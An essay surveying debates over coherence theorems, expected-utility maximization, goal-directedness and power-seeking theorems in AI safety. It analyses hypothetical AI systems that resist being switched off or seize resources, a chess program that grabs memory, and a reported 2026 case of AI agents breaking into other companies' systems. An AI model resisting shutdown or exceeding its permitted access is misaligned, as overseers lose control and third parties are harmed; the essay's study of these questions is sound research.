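Some of the replies were about the title. One critic called it straightforwardly wrong, since the theorems exist and clearly concern coherence, and compared it to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's theorem has assumptions that can fail. Others preferred a looser definition, which counts any proof that avoiding some sort of self-defeating behaviour gives an agent some sort of consistency. Thornley was happy for people to use the term that way. But he argued that whichever behaviour and consistency they choose, either nobody has proved the theorem or it doesn't support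 the conclusion that advanced AI will look like an expected-utility maximizer. I think that answer is right, although a less combative title might have prevented some of the dispute.

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem on the spot. The complete class theorem assumes transitivity and completeness, so he offered a money-pump argument for each. For transitivity, he used circular trades. For completeness, he said he would swap any two goods an agent can't compare in whichever direction helped him complete a cycle, and "I don't expect you'll be objecting". Thornley replied that the first argument rules out only cyclic preferences and that his own policy blocks the second, because an agent following it refuses any swap that would leave it with something worse than it has already turned down.

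Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley said that a rock counts as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete. Yudkowsky still wanted to see an agent do something incoherent without being dominated, and Thornley's answer stayed abstract. The egg and the album can provide a case. An agent with the album swaps it for the egg alone. Someone then lets it exchange the egg for either the egg with a dollar or the album, and it takes the album back. To fit these choices, a utility function would need

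u(A−) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(A) > u(A−),

which is impossible. But the agent ends up with the album, and there was nothing on offer that it likes better.

Transitivity gave Thornley more trouble. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, with a gap between A and C. It might pick C over A, pay a penny to swap C for B, then pay another to swap B for A, ending up with the option it could have picked at first but two pence poorer. Thornley said that an agent that knew about these offers would see that C leads to A minus two pence, and would keep A. The reader who had proposed the case noticed that such an agent would even pay a penny for A to avoid C and the offers that follow, though it might pick C if no offers were coming. Thornley was inclined to call that behavior irrational, but it isn't dominated. He also admitted that he had become less convinced that advanced AI systems will know their trades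 in advance. This matters for completeness as well, because his proof relies on the same assumption.

In *Let's look for coherence theorems*, published in May 2023, someone else tried to work out what the missing theorem would be. The essay conjectures that in games with one player, who may have to act many times and is uncertain about some hidden fact, every strategy that doesn't maximize expected utility is dominated by some other strategy. It then disproves the conjecture with a game about a hidden whole number. The player can refuse to play and get 0, or name a number, losing if it matches the hidden one and winning otherwise.

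Refusing is undominated, because any number the player names might be the hidden one. But refusing can't maximize expected utility. Suppose losing is a million times as bad as winning is good. At most 1,000,001 numbers can each have a probability of at least 1 in 1,000,001, so some number is always less likely than that, and naming it has higher expected utility than refusing. The essay adds that the conjecture is true when only the first choice matters. This presumably assumes finitely many options, since the player could name the number in a single turn. The essay doesn't settle whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed limit on their length.

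The counterexample is weaker than Thornley's egg example because it needs an infinite supply of numbers, which no real machine will have. A reader objected that refusing a bet on such good terms means passing up free money. The author replied that calling the odds good assumes that the player has probabilities, which is part of what the theorem is supposed to prove.

Charlie Steiner made what I consider the best objection to Thornley's policy. Steiner wrote that the agent has incomplete preferences and a memory on the inside, but from the outside it seems to value equally whatever it first had trouble comparing. If it runs long enough, its past choices will constrain it so much that it acts as if its preferences were complete. Thornley agreed that this would happen after a wide enough variety of decisions. But an agent that has chosen the egg over the album is committed only to avoiding things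 worse than the album. It can still have a gap between the egg and the album, or between the egg and the album with a dollar. These gaps might take a very long time to close, or never do so.

Several participants doubted that a capable AI would have gaps in its preferences. One expected an advanced system to think harder about the egg and the album until it knew which it valued more, since the extra computation would take few resources. Another suggested three ways a useful system could end up with gaps: working out a complete ranking may take too much computation, the system may learn its values from people whose own preferences are incomplete, or its developers may train it to fall back on a default action in unfamiliar situations. None of these is far-fetched, and developers might want the last one.

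Vanessa Kosoy thought the whole dispute was about a weak version of the argument. In her view, "coherence theories" matter more than coherence theorems, and the case for expected utility doesn't rest on any one theorem, so a flaw in one set of axioms does little to weaken it. Thornley answered that people on LessWrong had relied on the weak version for years, and that the mistake has practical consequences, because gaps in an agent's preferences might help in designing AI that lets people shut it down.

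Kosoy's reply resembles Lakatos's view that scientists should judge a whole series of theories rather than a single result, though she didn't mention him. Her reply defends the modelling claim well but supports the predictive claim much less, because a body of theory can be fruitful even when one of its assumptions is false of the systems it describes, as with Newton's first model of the solar system.

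### A committee that signs a contract

We can often describe an agent with preferential gaps using several utility functions instead of one, so that it prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. In 2019 John Wentworth interpreted this as a committee of subagents, each a utility maximizer with a veto. He concluded that a financial market of such traders has no utility function, although nobody can exploit it. His smaller example was an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom.

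Thornley noted that such a committee can still miss a gain. If it trades only when it strictly prefers the new item, it will refuse to swap the egg for the album, so it will never be offered the egg and a dollar in exchange for the album.

By 2023 Nate Soares had persuaded Wentworth that the committee was a mistake for another reason. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that the subagents can all do better by signing a contract, which fills in the missing preferences. In the paper's example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Their utilities for the three disputed toppings are as follows.

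| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell suppose that offers arrive at random, but a simpler version is enough to show the gain. In this version, the pair start with mushroom or anchovy and receive one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy.

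| Chance of starting with mushroom | Agreement | Final pizza | John's average utility | David's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | None | 1/2 mushroom, 1/2 anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1/2 | Both give up their vetoes | 1/2 anchovy, 1/2 pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | None | 1/4 mushroom, 3/4 anchovy | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | Both give up their vetoes | 1/4 anchovy, 3/4 pepperoni | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 1/4 | John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 3/4 anchovy, 1/4 pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.75 |

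When the two starting points are equally likely, both gain half a unit by giving up their vetoes. When anchovy is more common, David would lose from this deal because he would give up anchovy too often. They therefore randomize, giving up anchovy with a probability of only 1/3. The chance of ending up with anchovy then stays at 3/4, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works whenever there is a preferential gap, which they call strong incompleteness. An agent without such a gap already has a utility function, so they conclude that contracts will turn any committee into a single maximizer.

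Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this loss. When John and David keep their vetoes, they never accept anything worse than a topping they have turned down. The loss appears only when we compare their chances across both starting points. Someone who accepts the independence axiom and plans the whole game before it starts will see that half anchovy and half pepperoni is better than half mushroom and half anchovy, and will plan to accept both trades. This counts against leaving gaps open, and I find it harder to dismiss than Chang's money pump.

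This still doesn't prove that gaps will disappear. Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as intuitive rather than rigorous, and they list several problems with it. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is strange unless a designer or a training process set up the contract for them. They also have to agree about how likely each offer is. If they expect to trade a pizza again later, its value changes as time runs out or as they learn more, so the contract has to allow for that. The gain also depends on which offers arrive. If the pair only ever start with mushroom, giving up the vetoes leaves John with anchovy and gets him nothing in return.

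The argument also applies to economics. Most economists deny that a single utility function describes a real market. If they are right, the argument implies that the traders are missing a contract that would benefit all of them, and that whoever arranges it could charge a fee. The fact that real markets remain incomplete could also mean that such contracts are hard to arrange, and the same might be true inside an AI system.

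### The toy coherence theorem

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about an agent that moves through a series of states. Its current state and action fully determine the next state, and only the value of the final state counts. In the trivial case where every final state has the same value, every policy is optimal. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only in this case, because their choices conflict in a way that would require all the final states to be equally good.

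For example, a robot in a three-room house can move from any room to any other at each step, but it always stays where it is. If staying in the kitchen is optimal, no room can be worth more than the kitchen. The same is true of the bedroom and the hall, so all three must have equal value. Nobody can describe this robot as steering towards a particular room.

This is a modest theorem about consistency. It involves no uncertainty, so it can't support the independence axiom or show how an agent should weigh risks. One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that the theorem assumes the agent is trying to maximize utilities over outcomes. That assumption matters here because the robot behaves like the agent that keeps whichever pizza it has. If the robot has a preferential gap between every pair of rooms, it loses nothing by staying put. The theorem shows that no interesting utility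 function describes the robot, which Thornley would accept, but it doesn't show that the robot has wasted anything.

The commenter also accused defenders of switching between two claims. The easily defended claim is that we can represent a system as a utility maximizer. The frightening one is that the system will look like a maximizer internally, or with respect to the resources people worry about.

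### Bales's assessment

Bales thinks the coherence argument fails at continuity, but he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds. He attributes his disagreement with Thornley partly to their different aims. Bales wants to model how advanced AI will behave, so he defines preferences by what an agent is disposed to choose. He takes Thornley to be asking whether advanced AI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility.

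I doubt that this settles the matter. When the agent swaps the album for the egg and then takes the album back, an observer can tell from its behaviour alone that it is breaking the rules. Bales did not develop the point, and he added that some modified version of the argument might work even without completeness. One such version would claim that advanced AI will avoid both sure losses and paying a fixed price to remove ever smaller risks, though he was sceptical of it.

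His broader conclusion, that researchers should work with several models of advanced AI instead of relying on one, doesn't depend on who is right about completeness. He thought that for some purposes, a system's formal decision rule matters less than what goals it develops, if any.

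## Does maximizing expected utility imply pursuing goals?

Even if the coherence argument succeeds and advanced AI systems end up looking like expected-utility maximizers, that alone is no reason to worry. The frightening forecasts, such as a machine that resists being switched off, are about machines that pursue goals. The argument therefore needs a second step showing that expected-utility maximizers are goal-directed, meaning that they reliably act to bring about particular outcomes in the world.

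In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argued that no theorem shows that maximizing expected utility implies pursuing goals. He was disputing the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system must, as a matter of mathematics, pursue goals. He didn't deny that people might build goal-directed AI because it would be useful, and he later became more inclined to expect that they would.

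### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah gave an exact recipe for the trick that makes even a falling stone count as a utility maximizer. Let a history h be everything a system has observed and done so far, and let its policy be the rule that determines its next action after each history. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise,

and add up U over all the steps.

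Suppose a robot twitches left or right according to random numbers stored in its memory. The numbers make it twitch right and then left. If it had started with a left twitch, they would have made it twitch left again. Over two steps, there are four possible sequences of twitches.

| First twitch | Second twitch | U at step 1 | U at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Left | 1 | 1 | 2 |
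| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left | Left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot does the only thing that scores 2, so it maximizes U. With different random numbers, the recipe gives a different function, and the robot maximizes that one. If the twitches are truly random, the robot maximizes a function that gives every twitch the same utility, because any choice is then optimal. None of these functions helps anyone predict the next twitch, since writing the function down requires already knowing the twitches.

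Shah assumed that runs never end early. If they can, the recipe needs a small repair, as a co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out. Suppose a run lasts up to three steps, but the first right twitch tips the robot off a table and ends it. Following the policy then gives a total utility of 1. Starting with a left twitch gives 0 at first but leaves time for two more twitches worth 1 each, so disobeying the policy gives a higher total. Assigning utility 0 to every step after the first departure from the policy fixes this.

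Shah's twitching robot is a random number generator wired to some motors, and it isn't trying to twitch. Some readers thought such a robot could still be dangerous, because it might guard its power supply to keep twitching. A machine built to twitch as often as possible might well do that. If Shah's robot breaks down, it stops, and the recipe produces a utility function that assigns 1 to breaking down at exactly that moment.

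The robot also doesn't look intelligent. Shah answered that it could contain an excellent model of the world that never affects its motors. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about people, and an argument that relies on it is no longer purely mathematical.

Functions of Shah's kind are also a problem for the familiar warning that maximizing a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. If one of them mistakenly gives 1 instead of 0 to a history in which somebody stubs their toe, the only harm is a stubbed toe. The warning applies to functions that are wrong about something general, such as whether people care if their experiences are real, and a machine that maximizes one of those already has a goal.

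### World states and whole histories

The recipe works because U depends on the whole history. Utilities can instead depend on world states, snapshots of the world at a single time. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then home again. Suppose she starts at home with £500 and ends at home with £200. If only the final state counts, she has wasted £300, much as the agent with circular tastes in fruit spent three pennies to get its apple back. If the history counts, she has had a trip to Paris for her money, and the agent with the fruit could likewise claim to enjoy trading.

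Restricting utilities to world states rules out the twitching robot's utility function, provided those states contain no record of past actions. But the restriction is too severe. An honest election and a rigged one can put the same person in office, and people care about the difference even if no trace of the fraud remains. One reader of Shah's post concluded that states are too narrow and histories too flexible for most of the arguments people want to base on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

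Shah also argued that the theorem concerns the wrong subject. It shows how to describe choices under uncertainty compactly. Describing an agent's choices among ten outcomes pair by pair takes 45 entries, but a ranked list of ten is enough if its preferences are transitive. Lotteries over those outcomes give infinitely many options to compare, and von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that ten numbers still suffice if the agent satisfies their axioms. The theorem does not limit which outcomes get the high numbers, and the danger of AI presumably depends on that.

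He suggested imagining a universe in which an AI system can predict exactly what will happen. If advanced AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous there too. But the system never faces a lottery there, so independence and continuity don't matter. Apart from completeness, which Thornley disputes, the only axiom left is transitivity. It would be strange to infer that a system threatens humanity because it picks A over B, B over C, and also A over C.

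Even transitivity rules out no behaviour if outcomes are whole histories. To show that someone's preferences are circular, we would have to see them choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. But they make these choices on different occasions, and a Y offered on Monday and a Y offered on Tuesday have different dates, so they are different outcomes. Philosophers call this way of dividing up outcomes "fine individuation". One proposed remedy is to ask the person whether the date mattered to them, but then behaviour alone no longer establishes the inconsistency.

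One critic thought Shah's case was too narrow. Resources are limited everywhere, the critic argued, so coherence theorems should imply something substantial even about a bacterium looking for food. Shah agreed, provided that there are resources, the agent has no intrinsic preference about how it uses them, and it cares about something they can affect. Yudkowsky's hospital example meets these conditions because he stipulates that the administrator cares only about saving lives. If the administrator also enjoyed approving transplants, buying the expensive transplant and refusing the dialysis machine might not be a mistake.

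### Coherence for agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy agreed that the theorems don't imply goal-directedness, but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever meant that they do. She read him as claiming that if we assume an agent is goal-directed, coherence arguments imply that it maximizes expected utility, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying it. Omohundro's paper on the drives of AI systems fits this reading, because he defined an AI system as something with goals that it tries to accomplish. Shah thought that Yudkowsky's talks and essays left readers with the impression that the theorems do imply goal-directedness, whether he intended it or not.

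Kosoy's reading rescues the argument by making goals a premise. But she granted that knowing that goal-directed agents maximize expected utility "doesn't buy us much", since the claim is vacuous even for them without further constraints on the utility function. She still defended the modelling claim, and took its weakness as a reason to look for better assumptions than von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

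Kosoy disagreed more sharply with the hope that people could avoid goal-directed AI. She thought that protecting the world from dangerous AI would probably require elaborate long-term plans, and that the ability to make such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah offered Google Maps as a counterexample, since it finds good plans for people to carry out and never tries to acquire resources. Kosoy replied that Google Maps uses a model its designers supplied, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently sophisticated model will imply that resources and survival are useful.

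A system can represent that fact without acting on it, as Google Maps represents a shortcut without driving down it. Kosoy argued that it makes little difference whether a person or the system carries out the plan. If people can't understand a plan and follow it blindly, they have become an extension of the machine. If they can understand it, they might as well let the machine carry it out. This argument is persuasive for plans that nobody can check, but it depends on how people use the system, so it can't follow from a theorem about preferences.

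Shah and Kosoy came closer to agreeing when Kosoy distinguished strong from weak goal-directedness. She expected a well-designed AI system to be weakly goal-directed like its users, planning for the long term without fixed preferences. She still wanted to study the strong kind first, and compared skipping it to trying to understand molecules without understanding atoms.

### Short descriptions and impossible tables

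The function for the twitching robot seems like a cheat because it is a roundabout way of listing what the robot does. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez tried to turn this intuition into a definition. He proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected-utility maximizer.

"Best" can mean quickest. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what a player who wanted to win would do. It can also mean shortest. A program that predicts a constantly twitching robot can just print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that models the whole world and picks the twitches with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate. The choice of programming language changes the difference in length by at most a fixed amount.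 Yudkowsky built a similar safeguard into his measure of optimization.

The definition gives expected utility some content and connects it with danger. If the easiest way to predict a machine is to imagine wanting what it wants, we should expect it to do what we would do, including staying switched on and acquiring more computing power. Fernandez added that the details of expected utility might not matter much, and that a model with something like preferences and reasonably accurate beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently is probably enough. His definition would therefore work without the independence axiom.

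Shah had considered a similar definition himself but thought it would also cover harmless things. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best by supposing that the laptops are pursuing some goal, yet those laptops pose no risk of a takeover. Another reader replied that a mouse should count as goal-directed too, and that the danger grows with the power of the optimizer that the best model describes. The definition is also of limited use as a warning, because someone must work out how a proposed AI system behaves before they can tell whether a utility function predicts it best. By then they could check directly whether the system deceives anyone.

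The co-author who repaired Shah's recipe made a related argument about the size of policies. Consider a robot with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step. It can have 4 histories after one step, 16 after two and 4ᵗ after t. A policy that responds arbitrarily to each history needs a table with one entry per history. For 134 decisions, the table needs (4¹³⁴ − 1)/3 entries, or about 1.6 × 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any machine people build must therefore follow a much shorter rule, and perhaps capable machines with short rules tend to be goal-directed.

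The first half of this is certainly right, but Shah's robot passes the test. A random number generator is short, and so is "always take the option labelled A", another of his examples. Limits on size exclude nearly all policies, but they don't favour the goal-directed ones among those that remain. To favour them, we have to assume that the machine is also good at a wide range of tasks, which is close to what Shah's opponents were trying to prove.

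### Pressure towards coherence

Under the prediction-based definition, we still judge a system from outside. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace argued that this is the mistake. The first of her two objections to Shah's argument was that it is only about logical implication. Even if every behaviour is compatible with maximizing some utility function, coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

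Her second complaint was that a system's coherence depends on its internal preferences and beliefs, not on whether an observer can find a utility function for it. She imagined an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. An observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if its internal preferences are for gyms, better memberships and money, weighted differently in each comparison, then it is giving away money it would rather keep, and it has a reason to change.

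To show that such inner differences are real, she described two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. The other couple hasn't left because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars behave identically for now, but only the second is likely to drive off once the couple resolves their conflict.

Grace thought the pressure to become coherent could act in three ways: an agent might reform itself, its makers might improve it, or more coherent competitors might displace it. She also expected reform to leave an agent close to where it started. An agent with no clear answer on whether to trade between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is very unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of twitches. Because it no longer works against itself, it will also push the world more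 forcefully in some direction, as a car gets farther when two people with different destinations stop taking turns driving.

The agent with the red balls has something like a preferential gap, and Thornley's policy would let it keep the gap without ever suffering a sure loss. The pressure on it to become coherent may therefore be weak. Grace made no strong claim about this pressure. She pointed out that humans still fall for Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years, and she wasn't sure that an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform.

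Shah replied that she had misunderstood him. He accepted her argument for agents that care about something fairly simple, but denied that intelligence alone implies caring about anything. He thought it questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about things. He also thought it hadn't been obvious in advance that superintelligence couldn't come from expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by specialists.

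Grace answered by distinguishing weakly having goals (having some sort of drive towards something at least sometimes) from strongly having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Grace argued that coherence might turn the weak kind into the strong kind. Shah agreed that this argument makes sense, but didn't know how strong the effect is. Neither thought the argument works for a system with no goals at all. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Shah approved, says that advanced AI will be under some pressure to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed, "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness".

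### Ngo's health points

Ngo thought the agreement hid a deeper problem, which was that nobody yet knew what it means for a real agent to be an expected-utility maximizer. Shah had shown that defining expected-utility maximization by behaviour makes it apply to everything. Grace wanted to define it partly by what is inside an agent, but Ngo found that she fell back on behaviour in her footnote on what counts as a preference. He didn't believe, however, that her claim about reform was false.

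He drew a comparison with health points in video games, where characters die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die when they suffer enough damage, so something in them must resemble health points, but it doesn't follow that doctors should use the theorems.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, liked the comparison but drew a different lesson from it. Suppose someone proved that the best way to decide which patients to treat first is to give each person a number that falls by similar amounts after similar injuries. Kokotajlo thought that would be a great advance, even if "injury" remained undefined. Ngo agreed that it could help with triage, and he thought economists use utilities in much the same way. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points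 as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. In his view, people who design AI in terms of utilities make the same mistake by skipping concepts, such as instinct and desire, that would explain how a mind comes to have goals.

Adam Shimi, who was working on a definition of goal-directedness, hoped to save utility functions by allowing only those that make sense given some assumptions about how minds work. Ngo doubted this would work because the symbolic AI of earlier decades had tried to translate the concepts inside minds into mathematics and had failed badly.

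Ngo's criticism is a stronger objection to the words "expected utility" than to the rest of Grace's argument. Grace's footnote suggests that a preference tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This definition is behavioural but not empty, because it implies that the twitching robot, which favours no outcome when circumstances change, has no preferences. It is close to Flint's account of optimization, in which a system keeps moving towards the same target after a disturbance. With preferences defined this way, one can still argue that a system that works against itself will waste effort and come under pressure to stop. But the definition doesn't provide the exact weighing of risks that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms describe.

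### What theorems on instrumental convergence add

Maximizing expected utility doesn't by itself imply pursuing goals, so much of the later debate has been about which assumptions to add. Issawiki's *Coherence and goal-directed agency discussion* lists several candidates, including that the agent can turn extra resources into extra utility and that its reward function is typical. Mathematicians have proved theorems based on each of these two assumptions.

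Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, used the first. Their model is a toy universe of separate regions, some of which contain resources. They assumed that using additional resources lets the agent reach strictly higher utility than it could without them, so every optimal strategy uses them, even if they come from a region where people live.

An example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a machine makes one paperclip from each unit of energy. Its factory has 10 units, and a nearby town has 5, which take 1 unit to collect. If the machine values only paperclips, seizing the town's energy raises its utility from 10 to 14, so every optimal strategy includes doing so. If it also assigns utility 6 to leaving the town alone, that option gives a total of 16, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem doesn't apply to the twitching robot either, because the robot already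 has maximum utility and more energy can't increase it.

Alex Turner and colleagues assumed neither resources nor a particular utility function. In their setting, each state's reward is drawn independently at random from the same distribution, and the agent acts optimally and cares a great deal about the distant future. They proved that such agents tend to steer towards parts of the future from which they can reach more final states.

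Suppose a robot can either enter a cupboard that locks behind it or stay out and go to the kitchen, the bedroom or the hall. If each of these four places gets a random reward, each is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the robot should stay out of the cupboard is 3/4. In a house with a thousand rooms, the probability is 1,000/1,001. Like entering the cupboard, being switched off leaves the robot with only one possible outcome, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

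The result disappears if rewards attach to whole histories. The robot can stay out and send any of three commands, or go into the cupboard and send any of the same three. Each of these six histories is equally likely to be the best, and three begin with the cupboard, so the probability of staying out falls to 1/2. The theorem of Turner and colleagues therefore depends on restricting rewards to states, which Shah said nobody was entitled to assume, and on the reward function being typical of a random draw.

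Turner acknowledged that developers don't draw reward functions at random, but he thought this mattered little because the theorem still reveals a pressure on any optimal agent. He wasn't trying to prove that twitching or doing nothing is never optimal, since each is optimal for some reward functions. But both theorems are about optimal agents, and people will train real systems to perform well rather than optimally.

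A hypothetical example from the discussion of Shah's post suggests that a system can gain resources without being an optimal planner, or even having the concept of a resource. One participant observed that nobody had seen a superhuman chess program shut down other programs to free up memory, so theories that predict this weren't much use. Another described how it could happen. A chess program searches so many positions that the computer runs out of memory. The operating system closes some other programs to make room, the chess program searches further and plays better, and training reinforces the habit of searching widely at the start. The program never represents anything outside the chessboard. The first participant reasonably replied that a limit on memory would prevent this better than any theorem.

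Critics have also asked what the informal thesis means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, which Thorstad quotes in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, is that some things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Taken literally, this describes what would be useful to an agent, and a further premise has to connect it with what the agent will do. Thorstad notes that people use the thesis to argue both that AI will seek power, because power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and that AI will be difficult to align, because useful goals for which power has no value are hard to find. He challenges this appeal to instrumental convergence. Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that people have used the term so vaguely that it may never have predicted anything, and suspects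 that nobody can repair it. The two theorems avoid this vagueness because their assumptions are exact, but nobody has shown that an AI system satisfies those assumptions.

### Training on outcomes

The dispute over Shah's post resumed in 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI began breaking into other companies' systems in July, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). A defender of the coherence argument returned to the post and asked whether it was as bad as it looked.

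The defender began with the circular trade in fruit. In almost any environment where training scores depend on later outcomes, a strategy that runs in circles will score worse than one that doesn't, and training will remove it. Natural selection does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. Training would also remove a very strong preference for histories that contain circular trades, though one can always imagine a system that has one. The defender thought that the attack on Hugging Face, one of the companies the agents broke into, had succeeded for this reason. On this view, Shah's construction is correct but irrelevant.

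The most useful answer divided the argument into two parts. The first is that outcomes matter to the agent, and the second is that a competent enough agent to which outcomes matter will seek resources and resist interference. Shah had shown only that the second part needs the first, since an agent might want to reject all planning and act at random, and do so with great competence. Training on outcomes is a good argument for the first part, and developers increasingly train systems this way, for instance by rewarding a model when a program confirms that its answer is right. But that is an argument about training, and according to the reply, the defender had assumed for years, without saying so, that outcomes matter to the agent.

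The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. The person who gave this answer also very strongly expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. They insisted on the missing premise because no theorem guarantees it, which leaves room for alignment researchers to try to build an AI that also cares about how it acts. For example, such an assistant would refuse to deceive its user even when a lie would lead to a better result. Utilities over histories can easily describe this kind of system, but utilities over final states may not.

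The argument from training also has a gap. Training can remove a preference only if that preference lowers the training score. Two utility functions that agree on every history the system has encountered will get the same score, even if they differ elsewhere, so something other than the score has to favour the one that is only about outcomes. Simplicity plausibly does, because a desire to win is easier to learn than a long list of approved moves and also works in positions the list doesn't cover. Experiments are needed to show how far this holds for real networks.

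The claim that advanced AI will maximize some utility function over whole histories rules out no behavior, because Shah's recipe produces such a function for anything the system does. The claim that it will maximize a fairly simple function of outcomes does rule out some systems, including the twitching robot and the scrupulously honest assistant, and it can turn out to be wrong if the outcomes are stated in advance. A participant in the argument with Loosemore had suspected people of defending the first claim and drawing conclusions from the second.

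Newton's laws also need auxiliary facts to yield predictions, but those facts yield none on their own. The premise about outcomes doesn't depend on expected utility in this way, because a robot like Flint's has a reason to avoid being switched off whether or not it satisfies the VNM axioms. That premise is the source of most of what makes the forecast alarming, and the VNM theorem adds an exact description of how such a system would trade off risks.

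## Do agent foundations researchers treat expected utility as open to revision?

When Richard Loosemore accused MIRI of dogmatism about utility functions, one participant replied with a link to a thread where Nate Soares discussed possible reasons to move beyond them. According to this participant, Soares doubted most of the reasons but put the chance "that VNM won't cut it" at about 15%.

The estimate is second-hand, and "won't cut it" is a loose phrase. Soares may have meant that ideal agents can violate the axioms, or only that the theory won't be enough for alignment. Either way, he had some doubt about it. That doesn't settle the question for Lakatos, though, because a hard core depends on how researchers respond to problems. An astronomer in 1840 could have given Newton's laws an 85% chance of being right and still have attributed the unexpected path of Uranus to an unseen planet. Several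 agent foundations researchers have found that expected utility conflicted with something else they wanted, and their responses are better evidence than the probabilities they assign to the theory.

### Garrabrant and the coin that has already landed

Scott Garrabrant told DragonGod in a 2022 reply that expected-utility maximization is a mistake, and stressed that he meant the theory itself. This is a much stronger claim than the familiar one that humans don't have utility functions. His reason comes from a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging.

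A stranger who is extremely good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks an agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin has landed tails and each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
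| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that picks its policy before the toss will pay, but one that sees tails and updates on it will refuse, because it compares losing $100 with losing nothing. If the second agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would turn itself into the first. A reflectively stable agent wouldn't choose to change how it makes decisions, so Garrabrant concluded that it must be "updateless", meaning that it still cares about the possible worlds in which its observation came out differently. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has this feature because it chooses one policy to cover every possible observation.

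Garrabrant thinks the usual argument for the independence axiom depends on updating. In Yudkowsky's money pump for Allais's preferences, the player pays a penny to move a switch before a coin toss, then reconsiders after the toss and pays another to move it back. An updateless player with the same preferences compares whole plans before the toss. It prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so it moves the switch once and leaves it there. The pump fails because the player pays only one penny, for a gamble it prefers, even though no utility function fits its preferences.

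Several people objected that updateless decision theory itself maximizes expected utility, since the $4,950 in the table is an expected utility. Garrabrant agreed that people formulate it that way but said they don't have to. One could give the theory any complete ranking of lotteries, including one that violates independence, and it would pick the policy whose lottery ranks highest. He claimed only that rational agents need not have a utility function, and he didn't think anyone yet had a coherent decision theory to put in its place.

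The independence axiom doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, although one participant thought the mugging violated it directly. The participant argued that refusing is better than paying, but an even chance of paying or collecting the prize is better than an even chance of refusing or collecting the prize. Independence requires the third lottery, here the prize, to be the same in both mixtures, but the prize is $10,000 for someone who pays and nothing for someone who refuses. The mugging is therefore compatible with maximizing expected utility over policies, and only weakens one argument that everybody must do so.

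Vladimir Nesov, who had devised the mugging, took this further by arguing that coherence is a relation between several decisions. An updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of policy, so that decision has nothing to be coherent with. Garrabrant saw no disagreement between them. A further reply countered that updatelessness lacks any account of coherence, which a decision theory surely needs, and that expected utility is therefore "no more a mistake than updatelessness".

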